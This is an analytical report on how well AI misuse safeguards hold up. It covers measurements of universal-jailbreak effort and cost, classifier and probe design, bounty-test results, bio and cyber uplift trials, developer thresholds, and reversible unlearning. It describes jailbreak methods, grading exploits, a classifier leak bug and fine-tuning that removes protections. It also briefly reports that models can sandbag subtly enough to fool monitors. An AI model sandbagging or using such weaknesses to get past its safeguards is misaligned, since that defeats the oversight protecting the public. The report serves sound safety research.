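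The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues estimated testers' hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimates against testers' survey answers. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they warn that the self-reports may have inflated it. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours its own experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars.

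### The UK institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort required has varied widely. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. Both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and worked about equally well.

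The time needed to jailbreak a model depends as much on the subject of the request as on the model's release date. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, describes in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies calls time a rough metric. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

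The institute attributes these differences to how much developers invest in defences. There is only weak evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and covered many kinds of malicious request, so the figure may not hold for universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, it suggests that developers cannot rely on improvements in capability to make models resistant to attack.

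Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes but is still very little time. If an attacker could match the institute's experts, the safeguards would take one working day to break and would remove only about 3% of the risk in the worked example above. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. If a novice needed 40 working days, the same formula would put the reduction at 74%. The institute has not published an estimate of a novice's time, so its results are consistent with safeguards that remove very little of the risk or most of it.

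### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Several companies have added new layers of defence, and Anthropic has published the most detail about its own. Its constitutional classifiers are trained using a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medicines and high-school chemistry. The permitted list is necessary because a classifier trained only on forbidden material would block too many harmless requests.

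An unrestricted model writes the training examples, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreaks. They added these attacks to the training data, along with a large pool of harmless text from contractors. To extend the protection to a new danger, a developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

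The output classifier scores each reply after every token (a word or word fragment), but each training example has only one label, for the complete reply. Training adds up the classifier's errors across all tokens.

This creates a problem when two replies share a harmless opening and only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training pushes the classifier towards a score of 50% for the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The 2026 successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduces this problem by giving the error at each token *t* a weight:

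w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ)

Here *z_t* is the harm score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over the scored tokens *s* in the exchange. *τ* controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the classifier can give the opening a low score without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm cuts off the whole reply.

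### The 2025 test and the systems that followed

For the 2025 test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find security flaws. They estimate that 183 actively took part. The testers submitted 113 reports. Even when answers needed only half the detail, no report covered all ten questions, though nine covered more than six. At the stricter bar, no report covered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

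Even these scores probably overstate how much useful help the testers got. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points through length. One report appeared to answer everything, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Such errors are a good reason to test the whole product and not just the classifier.

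Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defense on a sample of the testers' prompts. The unrestricted model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and the model with refusal training to about 14%. Adding a classifier on requests cut the rate to 2%, and classifiers on both requests and replies cut it to 0.5%. The unrestricted model's rate is low because testers had softened many questions to get past the classifiers, so the comparison may be unfair to refusal training. But refusal training also did badly on a separate set of automated attacks, blocking 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with an improved pair of classifiers. Both results support the narrow claim that refusal training fails on its own, and count against extending that claim to every safeguard.

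The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. The improved pair added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs, but no human testers had targeted it.

Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack a practical version of the same design, and it did much worse than the prototype. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, taking 27 hours each on average. This version refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests, so part of the prototype's strength had probably come from refusing so many. The design was also weak against replies that are recognisably harmful only next to the request, because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the whole exchange, then reduced the computation the system needed in two further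 steps.

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at half the detail, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
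| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe first, classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The probe in the last system is a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces those numbers anyway. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a classifier overlap less than those of two classifiers. This matters for Redwood Research's plan, which fails if one trick defeats every monitor at once.

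Testers attacked the last system for about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If they had been finding them at random, at a rate of one every 580 hours, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. The rate of high-risk jailbreaks is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 queries on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed between tests.

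A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that a more determined team would find. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK institute reported that an automated attack could break even the strongest classifiers.

### The same attacks on different developers' models

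Unlike the institute, FAR.AI names the systems it compares. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026, it broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, most of them adapted from public papers, code and forums. It then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The full set of 360 harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on a few requests and dropped the combinations that did badly.

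Sixty-three of the random combinations were universal on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (about one in 16) and 18 on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro (about one in 56). FAR.AI estimates that finding one costs an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For cyber requests alone, the estimate for Grok was $24. Experience raised the success rate, with 77% of the red-teamer's combinations universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

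According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes the 75% bar in at least one subject, and the universal jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one. In biology, the red-teamer's combinations produced no universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The low price is therefore better evidence about cybercrime than about biological weapons.

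FAR.AI's automatic grading may also miss some jailbreaks. On 600 replies that humans also judged, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the bar. The grading was worst in biology, where it missed a third of real successes, so the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks.

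The $14,000 is a minimum for one search method. After a thousand failures in a row, up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still be universal. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often the most effective against well-defended models, because they cost too much at this scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included them and used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. A July 2026 announcement of an undisclosed technique, said to work on all leading models, is harder to assess because outsiders cannot check it.

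Models released in autumn 2026 can still be jailbroken. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It does not measure whether one method works on most requests. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer. Those attempts would also give the developer dozens of failures to detect.

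In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About three quarters of the participants never got a harmful answer, though some may hardly have tried. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A model's own refusals can get worse from one version to the next without users noticing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in one biology benchmark when OpenAI switched off its separate classifiers. Earlier models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers made up for the model's weaker refusals.

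### Whether jailbroken answers stay useful

A universal jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that a jailbroken model's accuracy was close to that of a similar model without safeguards. But two earlier papers, *StrongREJECT* (Souly and colleagues, 2024) and *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2025), found that jailbreaks can reduce the quality of a model's answers.

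Cunningham and colleagues measured how much Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under two jailbreaks that could get past the older classifiers. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 74.2% of the questions on the hardest part of GPQA correctly. It answered 32.3% correctly with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first jailbreak therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

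These findings are compatible, because the institute was looking for jailbreaks that keep the answers accurate. When it compares systems, it counts the time its experts need to find a jailbreak whose answers are nearly as good as an unrestricted model's. The average loss across all known jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to the loss from the best one, which is the one a capable attacker would use. Cunningham and colleagues also take the large gap between their two jailbreaks as a sign that attackers can probably find others that do less damage.

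Zhu and colleagues' tests of Claude models also suggest that the loss shrinks as models improve. It may still matter to a novice, who may not notice that a jailbreak has made the answers worse and would have to trust whoever supplied the jailbreak. Partial answers cause a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues modelled a project as a series of steps and assumed that the attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of them and partial information for the rest, in line with their best tester's results. In this model, the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude if the project has many steps. They call the model an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult.

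### From expert tests to real attackers

When testers find no universal jailbreak in the time they have, one may still exist, and attackers may find it as they improve. Davies says that over two years the institute's team has answered each advance in defence with a more sophisticated attack, and that the field is "a long way from cracking it" when defending against dedicated adversaries.

The tests may understate the difficulty for novices, since most of the evidence comes from specialists. The 2025 bounty programme admitted some motivated newcomers, but it also allowed behaviour that could get an ordinary customer banned. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times.

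But an attacker needs little skill once someone has published a working jailbreak. The institute's experts took ten minutes to break the earlier system because they could use a public method, and a novice who found the same method might have done nearly as well. The danger then depends on how quickly a jailbreak reaches the people who want it and how quickly the developer fixes it, and red-team tests measure neither. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity scale that would cover part of this gap. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the scale grades jailbreaks by how easy they are to deploy as well as by scope and capability gain.

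Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. However, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, still worked on the new model without any changes. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested.

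Safeguards also change after launch, which a single test cannot capture. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

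## Trials of how much an unrestricted model helps an attacker

Red-team tests measure how hard a model is to unlock, which matters only if the unlocked model is useful to an attacker. Its usefulness also determines whether the developer can make an inability argument. Researchers have tried to measure this usefulness by testing models directly and by giving them to untrained people. The gains were large on written tasks but small or uncertain in the laboratory, and the laboratory evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old.

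### From a threat to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could build an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument starts from the claim that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is too broad to test, so the template breaks it into narrower claims until each matches something an evaluator can measure.

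The developer begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The developer tests only the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system too weak to help with these will also be too weak to help with the rest.

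Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find hidden text in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws and another whether it can exploit them. The developer has to show, through experiments or expert judgement, that success on these exercises predicts success in a real attack.

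Evaluators measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, and the apprentices' score becomes the threshold the AI must stay below. They then test the AI in several setups, including one where a person asks it for help in a chat and one where it works alone as an agent. They include the agent test because an attacker with some skill could build an agent that achieves more than the chat does. If the AI scores below the threshold in every setup, the developer has its inability argument. Buhl and colleagues sketch a more general version with a list of capability "red lines", but do not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

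The assumption about easy risk models is weaker for AI than for people, because a model's abilities are uneven. By 2025, the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested gave better advice on failed laboratory experiments than human experts did, but struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish. A model could likewise fail an easy cyber task and pass a harder one.

The template also can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for these after release and take the model offline if necessary, but a developer can't take an open-weight model offline.

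The worked example is already out of date for the best models. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025 the best completed about half, and one had completed tasks that normally require ten years of human experience. The template uses different tasks, but a developer would have struggled to argue that such a model performed below apprentice level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic relied on classifiers to prevent misuse of the public version, so it was making a safeguards argument for cyber risk.

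### How a test can underestimate a model

An inability argument fails if the model can do more than the test revealed. The usual reason is under-elicitation, meaning the evaluators did not try hard enough to get the best out of the model. The UK institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup needed only about 13% as much generated text as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. A ten-point gain would have invalidated a safety case based on the model passing by five points.

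Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep refining the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort yields little improvement. How far they should go depends on the attacker. A novice will probably use the model without modifying it, while a government may have private collections of software flaws to train it on, which the evaluators cannot match. The template accounts for this by setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for later improvement.

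Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder to correct. The UK institute confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, and other research found that they can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors, especially on complex tasks. Detectors that read a small model's internal activity worked well, but the institute's methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. As of its December 2025 report, the institute had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases either, but the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

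Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when misuse is the only concern. That seems right for most attackers, since a model that hides an ability from professional testers may well hide it from a criminal too. Their main check for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, which should make it hard for the model to keep underperforming. The check can fail if the solutions are poor examples for that model.

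Tests can also overestimate how much a model helps an attacker, because a model's high score does not mean that a person can put its answers to use. The only way to find out is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Goemans and colleagues warn that the shortage of reliable data from such comparisons weakens the credibility of inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

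### Trials on paper

Participants in the earlier trials wrote plans. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had participants draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a model. Graders scored the plans written with Opus 4 about 2.5 times as high as those written without AI. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger protections, so it added them as a precaution.

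The UK institute asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions (a protocol) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute marks protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. It also tested some protocols in a laboratory to check that the marking was realistic.

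This is a large effect, though multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the chance of success by less than that. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply 54% with AI, or 2.7 times the chance. If only 5% had succeeded, it would imply about 20%, or four times the chance. Even at the bottom of the interval, a 20% success rate would rise to 41%.

Taken alone, this evidence would have cast serious doubt on the inability argument for biology by 2025. But an attacker with a protocol would still have to carry it out.

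### A trial in a real laboratory

Hands-on trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. Pilots like this can show how people use a model but have too few participants to measure a moderate effect.

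*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet with AI tools blocked or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Switching off classifiers does not in itself remove a model's refusal training, so an unrestricted model might have given somewhat more help.

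The participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks used a harmless virus and represented the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

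The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models cut people's chances by three quarters, multiplied them by two and a half or made no difference.

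Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than they saw. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. At the observed success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other measures suggest that the models helped more. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four main tasks, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group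 for 21 of them.

They then pooled all the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the results as a whole fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

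A drug trial that finds no significant benefit counts against the drug. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that the benefit is small, which takes more than the absence of a significant result. The top of the interval therefore matters more than the middle, and here the top is about 2.6. If AI raised an attacker's overall chance of success by that factor, expected harm would rise by the same factor under the uplift formula, and the invented example's one success every 600 years without AI would become one every 230. Some developers might accept that increase, but they could not claim that there was none.

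### Why the results on paper and in the laboratory differ

A model can write most of a protocol, and a novice who copies it out will get credit for it. In the laboratory, the novice has to handle the equipment, notice when something looks wrong and repeat the work until it succeeds, and text is a poor way to teach these skills. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

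Novices also have trouble noticing mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate. An expert might have caught the errors and asked a better question. Many benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language, so a high score may be a better guide to a model's usefulness for experts than for novices.

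Some participants may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a model can often give more information about a failed experiment from a photograph than from a beginner's description. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which weighs against this explanation. In the UK institute's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding is conclusive, because participants chose how much to use the models. Keen people may ask more questions and also work harder, and people who are stuck may ask more questions too.

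Both groups in the laboratory trial found the full sequence hard, and a real project would be harder still, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. This might suggest that a lack of practical skill will hold attackers back whether or not models are restricted. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument, listing growing cells among the hard parts of a biological attack. But more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the barrier for that skill at least was low even without AI.

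An attacker with a good plan may also not need to carry it out alone. A trained accomplice or an automated laboratory could supply much of the skill that the novices lacked, and then the results on paper would better indicate how much the model helps. The trial did not test this, and Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not hold in other settings, partly because of tools that automate laboratory work.

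### Why the 2025 result does not cover the models of late 2026

The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants gained access to GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times. Hong and colleagues date their results to "Mid-2025" in the title and say they may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk, which would require, among other things, a model fine-tuned for the task.

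The models themselves caused some of the participants' problems, and newer models may not. The wrong DNA sequences are the clearest example. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems released since the trial that make far fewer errors of this kind. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 came first on most of the company's and its partners' life-science benchmarks, including tests of protein design. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI, and the participants had only four hours of training.

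Other obstacles, such as a novice's lack of manual skill and having only eight weeks to learn, have little to do with the model. The effect of a late-2026 model on a novice in a laboratory could therefore be anywhere from the modest gain of 2025 to something much larger, and only another trial of this size could narrow the range. Such a trial takes months to run and more months to analyse. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after it ended. Developers now release models faster than that, so they must decide without an up-to-date trial.

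The participants were also beginners, so the results cannot show how much a model helps a trained scientist, who can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills. Developers worry about both groups and set separate thresholds for them.

### What the thresholds require

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing *novel* weapons.

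The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set similar thresholds. A "High" model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A "Critical" model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while a Critical model is still in development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a threshold for models that give attackers with low or medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company must make a safety case for its protections before it releases such a model widely.

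All three companies can still release a model that crosses the lower threshold, but they must switch to arguing that their safeguards against known weapons are adequate. Universal jailbreaks matter to that argument. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a section on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how the company deals with them.

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strict biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

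A company can meet a threshold's requirements on paper while its protections are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts from the company's own risk report that its biology classifiers did not check contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap does not show that any contractor sought a weapon, but it does show that a safeguards argument can be wrong for eleven months without anyone jailbreaking the model.

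### The latest verdicts

Anthropic no longer argues that its leading models are unable to help attackers with known weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, as it had treated Claude Opus 5 before it, and it did the same for Mythos 5.1. A developer may treat a model this way and apply the protections because it cannot show that the model falls short of the threshold, even if it has not measured any real uplift in a laboratory. These models may help novices only a little, and the safeguards may therefore remove little risk, but Anthropic does not claim that it can prove this, so it can't rely on that possibility.

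For novel weapons, Anthropic still relies on the model's inability, but with a smaller margin than before. It placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can apparently add substantially to the danger and stay below CB-2, because giving experts significant help falls short of replacing them, which is what the threshold requires. Being below CB-2 is therefore a weaker assurance than a strict argument that the model cannot give enough help to matter.

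Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, then changed the definition of the higher threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the document, that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might contribute to a novel weapon. The narrower wording is defensible if rare experts really are the bottleneck, because faster literature searches would then not produce many more weapons. But a model could remove some other bottleneck, if there is one, without reaching the threshold.

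In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the new threshold, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this verdict depends heavily on exercises with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test it identifies is one that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8.

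In November Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of the main exercise, in which experts used the model on one of two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. These are proxy tasks in the sense of the cyber template, so Anthropic's conclusion depends on how well they stand in for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

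Those time savings are large, but they are estimates by graders and participants, not measurements against people who worked unaided. The verdict stayed below the threshold because the quality of the work was too low. No report from this model or any earlier one has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

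Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks it unlikely that such a small improvement pushed the model past the threshold. But he doubts the method, in which Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen moderately and then makes a judgement. He wants to know what number would have led to the opposite judgement. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues' template sets a pass mark based on the scores of human apprentices. An equivalent for novel weapons is harder to find, because few people have the relevant expertise and none of them can demonstrate it safely.

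He also expects that someone will one day find a way around the failings that now hold these models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The trial of novices gives this worry some support, since experts and forecasters predicted a success rate with AI about five times the actual one, which shows how poorly people can predict what a model will add to practical work. They overestimated AI's help, but under-elicitation could cause the more dangerous error of underestimating it. If weak judgement is all that keeps a model below CB-2, a user who corrects for it with better tools, or a team of experts who supply the judgement themselves, might get past the threshold with a model that Anthropic has already released.

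## Experiments in removing dangerous capability from the model

If a developer can't rely on safeguards or a model's natural shortcomings, it could try to make a model that is good at most things but bad at a few dangerous ones. Researchers have tried this on small models. It works well for removing specialised knowledge in biology, but anyone with the weights can easily reverse it, and there is little sign that it would work for cyberattacks.

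### Hiding, erasing and never teaching

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so it cannot support an argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Unlearning is further training meant to erase that knowledge by lowering the model's performance on the dangerous subject while preserving it on others. Data filtering removes text on the subject before training, so the model never learns it.

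Unlearning takes less compute, because the developer can apply it to a finished model. But much of the knowledge it seems to erase remains in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Deeb and Roger used retraining to recover more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed. They measured recovery on facts left out of the retraining, so the model must still have held them. The attacks in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) often restored accuracy almost to the original model's level, and an attack aimed at biology could also restore knowledge of cybersecurity.

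Users can even undo this kind of protection by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and found that it quickly stopped working when the model was trained on ordinary Wikipedia text. Unlearning is therefore more like refusal training than its name suggests, and a developer who tests an unlearned model without trying to revive the knowledge may conclude that it is gone when it is only hidden.

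### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with complete data and some with filtered data. The filtering targeted "biothreat proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself.

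The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every training document for technical terms that an AI model extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It approves the roughly 92% that contain too few of these terms to be flagged. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the other 8% and discards those about the target subject. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The strictest version omits the classifier and discards every document the first stage flags.

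The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never shows the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept some of the knowledge, and more of it than models with circuit breaking did. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

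Next they tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. The researchers also added false information about the subject to the training data to make the models even harder to retrain. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores.

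A protection ten times better than earlier ones may still be weak. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run 100 steps of training can almost certainly run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the reported hardware hours that one such attack would cost about $50. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. If the same share held for a model that cost $100 million to train, reversing the filter would cost about $55,000 in computing. That is beyond the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000, but a well-funded group could afford it.

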